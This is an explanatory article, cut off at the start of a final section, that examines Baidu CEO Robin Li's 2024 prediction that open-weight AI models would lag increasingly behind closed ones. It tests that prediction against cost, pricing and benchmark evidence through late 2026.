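# Robin Li's 2024 prediction that open-source AI models would fall further behind

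## What did Robin Li predict in April 2024?

On 16 April 2024, Robin Li told a software developers' conference in Shenzhen that open-source AI models, which their makers release for anyone to run, would fall further and further behind closed models, which their makers do not release. Li (Li Yanhong in Chinese) is a co-founder, the chairman and the chief executive of Baidu, a Chinese internet company best known for its search engine. Baidu sold closed models at the time. ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) reports that the company began to move away from that approach in June 2025, when it opened access to its ERNIE 4.5 language model.

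### Baidu and ERNIE in early 2024

Li had steered Baidu towards AI well before chatbots became popular. Lancaster University's *Baidu’s Robin Li on Artificial Intelligence* records that in August 2022 two large Chinese cities allowed the company to run a ride-hailing service with no driver or supervisor in the car. In March 2023, a few months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, Baidu launched a chatbot called ERNIE Bot. It runs on ERNIE (Wenxin in Chinese), Baidu's family of language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue whatever a user types. According to Fortune (2025), Baidu claimed more than 100 million users by the end of 2023, and by February 2024 it said ERNIE was contributing to its revenue.

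Baidu's strongest model that spring was ERNIE 4.0. Li had demonstrated it on stage in Beijing on 17 October 2023 with a series of questions and answers, and said it matched GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. *百度发布最新版文心一言,自称与ChatGPT相比已经毫不逊色* (2023), a Bloomberg report in Fortune China, described Baidu as the front-runner among Chinese companies building such systems. It reported that ERNIE Bot had 45 million users and ChatGPT about 180 million.

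By April 2024 Baidu said Ernie Bot had more than 200 million users, apparently counting everyone who had signed up since launch rather than only regular users. Fan and Wang (2024) add in *Ernie Bot helps Baidu double down on AI push* that more than 85,000 business customers had built 190,000 applications on Qianfan, Baidu's platform for offering language models to companies. Li therefore had a business in closed models to defend, and he hoped the developers in Shenzhen would build on it.

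### Open-weight and closed models

A trained language model consists mostly of numbers, often many billions of them, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has these numbers and a powerful enough computer can run the model. A model is open-weight if its developer puts the numbers online for download, and closed if the developer keeps them, in which case other people can use the model only through the developer's app or paid service.

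Li and most news reports use "open-source" loosely, for models that can be downloaded. In ordinary software, the term means that programmers can read the source code, change it and rebuild the program. The Yicai journalist 吕 (2026), in *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑*, points out that a fully open-source AI model would come with its training code, its training data and a record of the whole process, but the makers of nearly all models called open-source publish only the weights. Users can run and adapt these models but cannot rebuild them. The licences also vary. The scholarly paper *人工智能时代的开源与闭源技术模式探讨* groups Meta's Llama 2 and 3, which have Meta's own licence, with Mistral 7B, which has the standard Apache 2.0 licence, because the training data of all three are closed. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, uses an even broader definition and counts a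 model as open if its maker discloses even one of its details.

The main open-weight models in early 2024 were Meta's Llama in the United States and Alibaba's Qwen in China. Caixin's *In Depth* (2024) describes Liu Ming, a designer in Zhejiang province who found closed models too expensive and too risky for his work. By the end of 2023 he was running Qwen-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, and he judged it as accurate as the closed alternatives. This is one person's opinion about one kind of task, but Li needed to persuade customers like him.

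Li was talking mainly about small models, which are cheaper to run than large ones but less able. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), a computer performs roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter in use, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about a tenth of the arithmetic of one with 70 billion. The cost of running a model is called the inference cost, and is separate from the cost of training it. Developers can make a small model more able through distillation, in which they put many questions to a large model, record its answers, and train the small model to reproduce them. The small model then keeps much more of the large one's ability than its size would suggest. Developers can also trim a large model directly, by deleting parameters that contribute little and then retraining the rest. Li called making small models out of a big one "dimensionality reduction",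 a phrase that means something else in statistics.

### The keynote of 16 April

Li gave a speech titled "Everyone is a Developer" at Create 2024, Baidu's conference for AI developers. He spent most of it presenting products. Pandaily's *Baidu CEO Robin Li* (2024), published the same day, lists the flagship models ERNIE 3.5 and 4.0, lighter versions such as Speed, Lite and Tiny, and three development tools, including ModelBuilder, which lets customers adapt models of various sizes. Li also recommended three directions to the developers, one of which was small models.

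Li's remark about open models was part of this pitch. He said that smaller models cut down from ERNIE 4.0 clearly outperformed open-source models of the same size, and cost clearly less than open-source models that performed equally well. He concluded, in Pandaily's English translation, that "open-source models will increasingly lag behind."

Li's two comparisons described how the models stood in April 2024, but his conclusion that open-source models would fall increasingly behind was about a trend. A small ERNIE model could beat a small Llama by the same margin every year without the gap growing. To support his conclusion, Li needed a reason to think that the large closed models, from which companies like Baidu derived their small ones, would keep improving faster than any open model. He had given his staff such reasons a few days earlier, mostly about money and computing power.

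He also offered few measurements. The striking numbers in the speech were about ERNIE's own progress. Fan and Wang report that Li said its inference performance had improved 105-fold since March 2023 and its inference cost had fallen to 1 percent of the original. (One divided by 105 is just under 1 percent, so these are probably the same measurement in two forms.) A hundredfold saving is impressive if true, but it compares ERNIE with an older version of ERNIE and doesn't show whether ERNIE or Qwen was cheaper for developers.

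A later account of Li's April remarks makes his point about cost more qualified. TMTPost's *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S* paraphrases him as saying at the April conference that open models may be cheaper initially but often lack the efficiency of commercial ones, whose providers spread resources and costs over many users. The article was reporting on a closed-door address in September 2024, in which Li again criticised the efficiency of open models. Despite his criticism, Baidu's development platform carried open models alongside its own, according to the summary printed with Caixin's article.

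### The internal talk of 11 April

People often merge the keynote with a talk that Li gave inside Baidu the week before. Liu (2024) wrote on 12 April, in *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu’s Li Says*, that Li gave the talk "yesterday", meaning 11 April. Another report from 12 April, passed on by the forum user tidb狂热爱好者 in *Robin Li does not open-source Wenxin Yiyan*, called the talk only "recent", so 11 April may be the day it leaked. TechNode described it as an internal memo. Either way, it came before the keynote, and Li was addressing employees, not customers.

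In an internal speech in April 2024, Robin Li predicted that closed models would lead in ability continuously, not just temporarily, and said that only closed models had a real business model. The Chinese headline of Futu's *Li Yanhong's internal speech revealed* summarizes his view as 大模型开源意义不大 ("there is little point in open-sourcing large models").

Li's forecast to his staff was weaker than the one he gave developers in Shenzhen. He told his staff that the best closed model would remain more capable than the best open-weight model, while he told the developers that this gap would grow. If the gap stayed the same for ten years, only his forecast to the staff would be correct.

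Caixin reported in June 2024 that Li had said opening large models did not make sense, and that closed ones would gain an expanding edge as the technology advanced. The same article includes an early reply from Zhou Hongyi, the chief executive of the Chinese security company 360, who told a forum at Harvard in April that it was "nonsense" to call open models inferior. Zhou was disputing that open models were worse at all, which is a separate question from whether they would fall further behind. Someone could agree with Li that they were worse in April 2024 and still expect the gap to close.

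### Four ways to read the prediction

In the two speeches, as the press reported them, Li did not say when the prediction should come true, which benchmark (a standard test for models) should be used to check it, or how large a gap would count. His remarks that month support at least four different claims, each of which could turn out true or false independently of the others.

1. *The best open-weight model falls further behind the best closed one.* This is the plainest sense of "increasingly lag behind", and the one that most people have in mind when they quote it. The answer can depend on the unit. One can measure the gap in benchmark points, or in months, by asking how long open models take to reach a score that closed models have already reached. Suppose that closed models gain one point a month and open ones trail by six months: the gap is six points. If progress on both sides then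 doubles in speed and open models still trail by six months, the gap becomes twelve points. It has doubled in points and not moved at all in months. A test that is nearly used up has the opposite effect, since two models that both score close to 100 cannot be far apart on it, whatever their real difference.

2. *Open-weight models lose to distilled closed models of the same size.* Here Li was making a direct comparison, so this is the most specific of the four claims. It is also awkward to check, because developers of closed models seldom publish parameter counts. Even a published count can mislead. In the same keynote Li recommended the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only part of its parameters for each token. ChinaTechNews gives the figures for a recent case, Baidu's own ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base: 280 billion parameters in total, 14 billion of them active at a time. By memory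 it is a very large model, and by arithmetic per token a fairly small one. A fair test would have to fix one of these measures, and it would have to admit open-weight models that their makers had distilled too.

3. *Open-weight models cost more to run at equal ability.* Li made this claim in both speeches, and in the internal talk he added that closed models would also respond faster. The difficulty is that cost and price are different things. A company that runs an open-weight model itself pays for chips, electricity and staff, including the hours when the chips sit idle. A company that uses a closed model pays whatever its developer charges, which may include a healthy profit or may be below cost to win customers. There is also a middle way, which is to rent an open-weight model from a hosting firm that spreads its expenses over many customers, much as Baidu does. Li's claim could hold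 against the company with its own machines and fail against the hosting firm.

4. *Openness cannot pay for itself.* This comes from the internal talk, and Pandaily's report of the keynote has nothing like it. It has nevertheless stuck to Li: ChinaTechNews, looking back in 2026, remembered him as a man who had dismissed open source as "a commercial dead end". Whether he was right depends on which income counts. A developer that publishes its weights gives up much of its power to charge for access, but it may earn the money back elsewhere. Alibaba, by the account in Caixin, used its open models partly to promote its cloud services, which rent out computing power. If only the sale of model access counts, Qwen could be a failure by Li's standard. If cloud revenue counts, it need not be. And a parent company with enough other income could go on paying for open models that lose money, so Li could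 be right about the business and still wrong about which models end up ahead.

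## Why did he expect open models to fall behind?

Li gave most of his reasons outside the keynote, in the internal talk of 11 April 2024, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 4 July, and in a second internal talk that the news outlet Sina Technology published on 11 September. His argument has five premises: small models inherit the lead of the large closed models they come from; outsiders cannot improve a published model; only closed models bring in the money to pay for chips and talent; a shared service uses its chips more fully than a private user can; and gaps between models widen with time, even when benchmark scores look level.

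### Small models inherit the lead of large ones

In April Li said that the strongest models in China and the United States were closed. According to the news report that tidb狂热爱好者 copied, he held that the small models cut down from them were also better than open ones. Sina Technology's *Li Yanhong* (2024) reports that in Shanghai he argued that an open model needs more parameters to match a closed one, so it costs more to run and answers more slowly.

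His example was Baidu's work on a tool for writing novels. Baidu began with an open model, moved to a lightweight one and then to ERNIE 4.0, its flagship, and got much more usable text. But Baidu had moved from a small model to a large one as well as from open to closed, so the example can't show that a closed model beats an open one of the same size.

Li also relied on two unstated assumptions. The first was that nobody would publish the weights of a flagship model. If somebody does, anyone can make small models from it that inherit its strength, as ERNIE's small models did. The second was that only the owner of a closed model can distil it. Distillation needs the large model's answers, which any paying customer can collect, although the developer's terms may forbid using them this way. *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, an August 2025 study by Nous Research, explains that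 most closed developers hide the raw reasoning their recent models write before answering, so that competitors cannot train on it.

### A published model is not like Linux

Programmers around the world develop the Linux operating system together, so when one of them fixes a fault, the others build on the fix. Li said in his September talk, translated in Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024), that language models don't improve this way. People who download one get "a bunch of parameters", as he put it in Shanghai, and still have to train it further for their own task and for safety. In April he had used Llama as his example. Meta invites people to contribute data and code, but Liu quotes Li as saying that "it is not a co-developed product."

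This is mostly right about weights, since nobody can read through billions of numbers, find the wrong one and send in a correction. But programmers do work together to improve the software that runs the models. Nagle and Yue (2025) point out in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that companies hosting open models rely heavily on vLLM, an open-source program for serving them. Improvements to vLLM can make every open model cheaper to run.

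The comparison with Linux also gives no reason to expect open models to fall behind. It only removes one reason to expect them to catch up. OpenAI's customers cannot repair GPT-4 either. Meta's employees build the next Llama much as OpenAI's employees build the next GPT, and which company leads depends on which can pay for more researchers and chips.

### Money buys chips and talent

Li argued that closed models make money, which their developers can spend on chips and researchers. These help them build a better model, which brings in more revenue to spend on the next one. Of the five premises, this one supports his forecast most, because it explains how a lead could grow rather than stay fixed.

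Sales figures from 2025 fit the first step. Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models from many companies. Between May and September 2025, open models handled about 21 percent of its tokens but brought in only 4 percent of its revenue. In the week of 14 September, customers spent $2.7 million on closed models from the American company Anthropic and $76,000 on models from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose open models earned the most. DeepSeek would not have received all of that $76,000, because the payment goes to whoever runs the model, and 16 providers were offering DeepSeek-V3. OpenRouter carries just under 1 percent of the market, so the sample is small.

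Alibaba, however, was using its open models to win customers for its cloud services. The day after Li spoke, Zhou Jingren, the cloud business's chief technology officer, argued in Shanghai that most developers and smaller companies could not afford to train a large model, and that Alibaba's open models were narrowing the gap with closed ones. Longport's *Alibaba Cloud's Zhou Jingren* (2024) reports that in two months downloads of Alibaba's open models had doubled to more than 20 million, while the business customers of Bailian, its platform for renting models, had grown from 90,000 to 230,000. The customer growth would be a good answer to Li if openness had caused it, but Zhou linked it to the price cuts Alibaba had made on 21 May, which included 97 percent off its flagship model.

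In September, someone at Baidu asked Li whether open models would destroy the business of closed-model companies by narrowing the gap. Li responded by talking about efficiency instead of ability, and said open models were "not enough" in that respect.

### Busy chips and idle chips

Li argued that the customers of a commercial model share its development costs and its chips. In the September talk, he said that every version of ERNIE ran at over 90 percent utilisation, and he doubted that a company running its own copy of an open model could keep its chips as busy.

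A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a chip costs $2 an hour and can produce 10 million tokens an hour at full load. Then

cost per million tokens = $2 ÷ (10 × utilisation).

| Who runs the model | Utilisation | Tokens per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer serving its closed model to many customers | 90% | 9 million | $0.22 |
| One company running its own copy of an open-weight model | 10% | 1 million | $2.00 |
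| A hosting firm serving an open-weight model to many customers | 90% | 9 million | $0.22 |

The company that runs its own copy pays nine times as much per token, and Li was right to warn about this. But the hosting firm pays the same per token as the closed developer. The extra cost comes from idle chips, which would make a private copy of any model expensive to run, so it isn't an argument against open weights.

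Li asked his staff, "Do open-source models provide computing power for you?" Open weights don't come with computing power, but many companies provide it. Lambert's *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026) uses three of them, Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI, to gauge the size of the market. Li's point about shared development costs weakens his argument here, because a hosting company that downloads free weights has no such costs to pass on.

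Li made a better version of the argument in Shanghai. Many companies modify open models, and a modified copy can no longer share computing power with other copies or benefit when the developer upgrades the original. A host can't pool requests from customers who all use different weights. LoRA, a common method of modifying models, eases the problem. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, so a host can in principle keep one shared copy and add each customer's extra weights to it. A company that retrains the whole model still has the problem Li described.

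He supported the 90 percent figure with the number of calls ERNIE handled each day, a call being one request from a program to the model. Wallstreetcn's English translation puts this at over 6 billion, which is almost certainly a mistake for over 600 million. Liu (2024), in *Ernie Chatbot Use Soared 12-Fold in First Half, Baidu's Robin Li Says*, reports that Li told investors on 22 August that the number had recently passed 600 million. In early November it was 1.5 billion, according to Yicai's *This Round of AI LLM Boom Is Not a Bubble*. Over 600 million is consistent with the August and November figures, while over 6 billion is not. Chinese counts large numbers in units of 100 million, so it is easy to be off by a factor of ten when translating. Even the corrected number can't confirm the 90 percent, since utilisation also depends on how many chips Baidu kept running.

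### What open models cost in practice

Open models are cheap to rent, as expected if hosting firms can keep their chips busy. Nagle and Yue found that in the summer of 2025, the use-weighted average price on OpenRouter was $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. At the illustrative chip prices above, even a company running its own copy of an open model would pay less per token than the closed-model average if its chip was busy more than about 11 percent of the time.

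Li's claim, however, was about models of equal ability, which the two averages don't compare. Alibaba's open Qwen 235B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 are a closer test. Qwen scored higher on tests of science and programming and cost $0.18 per million tokens, against $2.00 for GPT-4.1. Nagle and Yue also calculated what users of open models would have paid if they had switched to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Their spending would have risen by 1.0 to 3.5 percent of OpenRouter's total revenue. Since open models accounted for only about 4 percent of that revenue, their users' bills would have gone up by roughly a quarter to four-fifths. So open models were still cheaper at equal ability, but by far less than the averages suggest. Nagle and Yue presume that the cheap closed alternatives, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite, are distilled from larger models, as Li had recommended.

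These figures are prices, but Li was talking about costs. When 16 companies offer the same model, competition should push its price down towards the cost of running it. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5, so its price could include a large profit. Still, the low prices of open models show that open weights aren't inherently expensive to serve.

Prices per token can also mislead because some models use many more tokens than others to answer the same question. Nous Research gave dozens of models simple knowledge questions, mathematics problems and logic puzzles. Gizmodo's *Open-Sourced AI Models May Be More Costly in the Long Run* reports that the open models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as the closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple questions. At Nagle and Yue's average prices, an open model that uses four times as many tokens still costs half as much per answer,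 while one that uses ten times as many costs about a quarter more. The actual comparison is less favourable to open models, because those averages are for the text a user sends in, and developers usually charge more for the text a model writes. The researchers concluded, in a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *That cheap open-source AI model is actually burning through your compute budget*, that the closed models' lower token use "often compensates" for their higher prices.

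This is the best evidence for Li's claim about cost, though it has little to do with idle chips and doesn't follow from closed weights as such. The Decoder's *Higher token consumption can reduce the efficiency of open reasoning models* notes an exception in the same study, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which reasons very briefly. *OckBench* (2025), which later tested the same problem, still found a general gap between open and closed models. It also found that models with 7 billion parameters and similar accuracy could differ more than threefold in the tokens they used, and it traced this difference to training methods and data. Closed developers may have more reason to train for short answers, since longer ones use more of the chip time they pay for.

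By 2026 the discount depended on the open model. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) uses traffic data from Vercel's AI Gateway, a service similar to OpenRouter. It reports that in July open-weight models cost about a seventh as much per token as the leading closed ones. But the two newest, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, cost more than eleven times as much as DeepSeek's models and still saw substantial use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model at 60 percent of the closed leader's price in September. Open models have also made closed ones cheaper. Business Standard (2026) reports that Mozilla found the price of GPT-4-level performance fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, and gave open models much of the credit.

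Customers began using open models more. On Vercel's gateway, the open-weight share of tokens rose from 11 percent in April 2026 to 36 percent in July, and Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports 56 percent for August. On OpenRouter, the share was about a fifth in 2025, and the investor Tunguz found that it was 69 percent in June 2026. Token counts overstate the use of open models, though, because a model that uses three times as many tokens per answer counts three times as much for the same work. Business Standard notes that open models led OpenRouter in tokens but not in requests. Lambert, who collects such figures, calls all existing measurements of open-model use "incredibly imprecise".

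### Gaps that widen and scores that hide them

In September 2024 Li told his staff not to trust the benchmarks on which new models seemed to match OpenAI's best. He said developers guess which questions will be on a test and prepare their models for them, so models with similar scores can differ a great deal in real use. He did not let Baidu's engineers compete for rankings. He also expected the real differences to grow, because few companies could keep investing for years or even a decade.

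This last premise depends on the one about money, and it applies to any two models, open or closed. An open-weight developer with a rich parent company could outlast a closed start-up. The premise also makes the forecast harder to refute, since Li could dismiss any narrowing of the gap in scores by saying the scores were wrong. To his credit, he also proposed testing whether a model meets users' needs in particular applications.

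Customer spending is a rough measure of that, and here the evidence supports Li's view more. Nagle and Yue found heavy use of closed models even where an open one scored higher and cost less. Moving all of that use to the better open models would have cut average prices by about 70 percent. Customers may have seen advantages in the closed models that benchmarks missed, as Li would expect. But they may also have stayed out of habit, trusted a familiar brand or avoided Chinese models, and Nagle and Yue could not separate these explanations.

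Li also said in September that a company that always stays six months ahead of its competitors has won and might hold 70 percent of the market. The gateway figures for July 2026 roughly fit this claim. Anthropic took 65 percent of spending with 30 percent of the tokens, although customers could switch models by changing one line of code. But if Li was right about the value of a steady lead, his business did not need open models to fall further behind.

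### Li's critics and Baidu's interest

Other Chinese executives attacked the argument in 2024. Some, including Zhou Hongyi of 360, denied that open models were inferior. Li answered them in Shanghai that many people confused open models with open-source code. He was returning to the comparison with Linux, but his answer doesn't show that open models are worse.

Fu Sheng, the chief executive of the internet company Cheetah Mobile, had a subtler objection. He called paid closed models a "stupid tax", according to TMTPost's *Cheetah Mobile CEO Calls Paid Closed Large Model as "Stupid Tax"* (2024). He said some companies spent millions a year on one and got a showpiece that their employees could not use. He granted that closed models might be slightly better, and that no open model had overtaken GPT-4 in overall ability. But he argued that open models were good enough for many tasks, and that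 their many users gave developers a huge amount of feedback. Li argued in his Shanghai speech that a company in fierce competition has to be more efficient than its rivals, which would make a merely good-enough model inadequate. That is fair for a company whose main product depends on the model, but much less so for one that wants to sort its invoices. Fu also raised data security, and a company may accept some idle chips in order to keep its data on its own machines. Fu had a commercial interest in the argument, as Cheetah Mobile was building a business in private, customised models.

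Li did accept that open models have a place in research and teaching, a concession that lost him no paying customers. *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech* (Liu, 2024) also reports this concession from the Shanghai speech. In September, Li added that people who want to understand how a model works are at a disadvantage without its source code.

Baidu had much to gain if developers believed the rest of Li's argument. Its development tools led them to build on its closed ERNIE models, and Caixin notes worries about how dependent on Baidu they would become. Baidu's AI cloud business brought in 5.1 billion yuan (about $700 million) in the second quarter of 2024, 14 percent more than a year earlier, while its advertising business was struggling. This commercial interest doesn't make Li's premises false, but he gave his staff a different reason in April for keeping ERNIE closed.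 He said that when Baidu launched ERNIE in 2023, the company expected the market to have several open models anyway, so one more would make little difference.

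## Did open models fall behind?

Since April 2024, the strongest open models have mostly matched, at release, closed models that were two to six months old. Open models have not fallen steadily further behind, but they have not caught up permanently either. The best-known examples came from DeepSeek in the winter after Li's speech, and they were also evidence against several of the reasons he gave for his prediction.

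### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. R1 followed in January 2025. DeepSeek made it by further training the base version of V3, so it has the same parameter counts. R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 does.

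Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain the extra training. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked them, by comparing the result with the known solution in mathematics or by running tests on computer code. Training then made each answer more or less likely, depending on how its reward compared with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

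If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. With this method alone, an early version of R1 called R1-Zero improved from solving 15.6 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek added other training to make R1 easier to read and better at ordinary conversation.

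The table gives the percentage of questions each model got right.

| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 87.2 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
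| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

V3 was roughly level with the two closed models that answer without long reasoning, and R1 was close to o1 except in recalling facts. DeepSeek chose these tests and ran them itself, except that it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. R1 also did well on a less partial test, Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. In its rankings adjusted for writing style, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January 2025.

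R1 carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. V3's original licence was stricter, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists it as "restricted use".

### What the cost figures leave out

DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.576 million and that the extra training for R1 cost $294,000. It calculated both figures by multiplying hours of chip time (2.788 million for V3 and 147,000 for R1) by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that the R1 figure is on top of the V3 figure, so R1 cost about $5.9 million in all.

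That total covers only the training runs that worked. DeepSeek states that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, and neither figure includes salaries. Guo and colleagues also mention failed attempts to use R1's training method on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but their cost table omits those attempts. The $5.9 million is not comparable to the hundreds of billions that, according to DW, American companies have spent on AI, because those sums pay for whole companies and their data centres. But it shows that a much smaller company than OpenAI could afford a single training run near the frontier.

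### Li's premises after DeepSeek

In his argument about small models, Li assumed that nobody would publish the weights of a flagship model. Meta had already done so in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model, and DeepSeek later did so twice. DeepSeek also distilled R1 by training open models from Alibaba and Meta on its output, and published six of the resulting models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

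The version with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent of the AIME problems, against 63.6 percent for o1-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model. It was slightly ahead in science, at 62.1 to 60.0, but behind in competitive programming, with a rating of 1691 to 1820. OpenAI has never published o1-mini's size, so these scores can't settle Li's claim about models of the same size. But they do show that distilling a large model can make small open models strong too. R1's licence also lets other companies distil it.

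DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund co-founded by Liang Wenfeng, who also runs DeepSeek. The fund, not revenue from a closed model, paid for DeepSeek's early research.

### The gap in days and in points

Settling a forecast about a trend takes the same measurement repeated over several years, not just two impressive models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides this using the Progress Index, a scale that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. For each major open model, Raschka measured how long its weights came out after the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score.

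| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 |

Open models' lag behind closed models grew and then shrank. R1 caused far more excitement than Llama 3.1 but was further behind. It was released on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024.

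Measuring the lag only on the days open models are released understates it, because the lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Epoch AI avoids this by averaging the lag over every day of a period. It compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 points, from January 2023 to October 2025, and by four months, or 8 points, from 1 January to 28 May 2026.

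This is a slight widening, but the margin of error on the 8 points runs from 7 to 11, so the gap may not have changed. The lag in months also depends on a rule that is generous to open models. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When it required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag in 2026 rose from four months to six.

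Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and scored 150.0. Less than six months later, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly an eleventh as many. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and later developers benefit from better methods. Still, Li's argument that money buys chips and chips produce a growing lead only works if a large advantage in computing power gives more than a few months' lead, and here it did not.

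### The gap during 2026

During 2026 the gap grew whenever a closed developer released a stronger model and shrank when an open developer did the same. Artificial Analysis's main score, the Intelligence Index, shows this pattern, although its figures are only roughly comparable because the company revised the test during the year.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reported that the best open model on 17 June was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by nine points. By 1 September, Mozilla found a gap of only three points on this index and five on Epoch AI's. On 23 October, Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a paid service. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that it scored 55, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. No open model had come so close to the top, though Kimi K3.1 Pro became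 open only when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

The closed developers then moved ahead again. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. The day before, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368. Kimi was the best open model with 337, a level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier.

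The gap narrowed between June and October and widened in November. Over the half-year, it grew slightly in points, from 9 to 11 or 12, but hardly changed in time. GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, and Kimi's lag was 93 days, or about 3.1 months. The two lags come from different indexes, but they are consistent with open and closed models both improving faster while the lag in months stays the same.

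Past trends have been a poor guide to how far open models would lag behind closed ones. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a line through the lags on the Intelligence Index since the summer of 2024 and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin had not believed the projection, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months over the same period.

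The outlook for open models is better when measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. Using data from the research group METR, Mozilla estimated that the longest tasks closed models could complete were 1.74 times as long as those open models could, a lag of about 4.4 months. But the length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, though Dborin's line is a reason not to count on that.

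Open models do worse in some fields than in others. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry of Epoch AI compared models' ability to find and exploit software weaknesses, and found the best open model six to seven months behind in October 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a UK government estimate of four to seven months in August, with the gap closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models could follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs.

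The US government also estimates a larger gap than the general indexes suggest. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. That estimate covers only one model, which may not have been the best open model available, since Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days before V4 Pro came out.

### What the scores may hide

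Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too favorable to open models. They tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. Li had made a similar complaint in September 2024. DeepSeek tried to keep test questions out of R1's training data. In mathematics alone, it removed about six million texts that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question, but it admits that this filter cannot catch reworded questions.

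Open models' practical use may also have lagged behind their benchmark scores. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic rich. The claim about R1 is surely too strong, since the model has 10.9 million downloads. But if the paper is broadly right, open models gained more ground between 2025 and 2026 than their scores suggest, which counts against Li's forecast, though it supports his distrust of benchmarks.

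The other problem is that closed developers do not release everything they have. Both Epoch AI and Raschka count only models that outsiders can test, so the best model inside a closed company may be months ahead of the best one on sale. This makes the true gap larger, but it would support Li's forecast of a growing gap only if companies now hold back more than they did in 2024, which public scores do not measure. Unreleased models also make no difference to a customer choosing between models.

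### Training on closed models' answers

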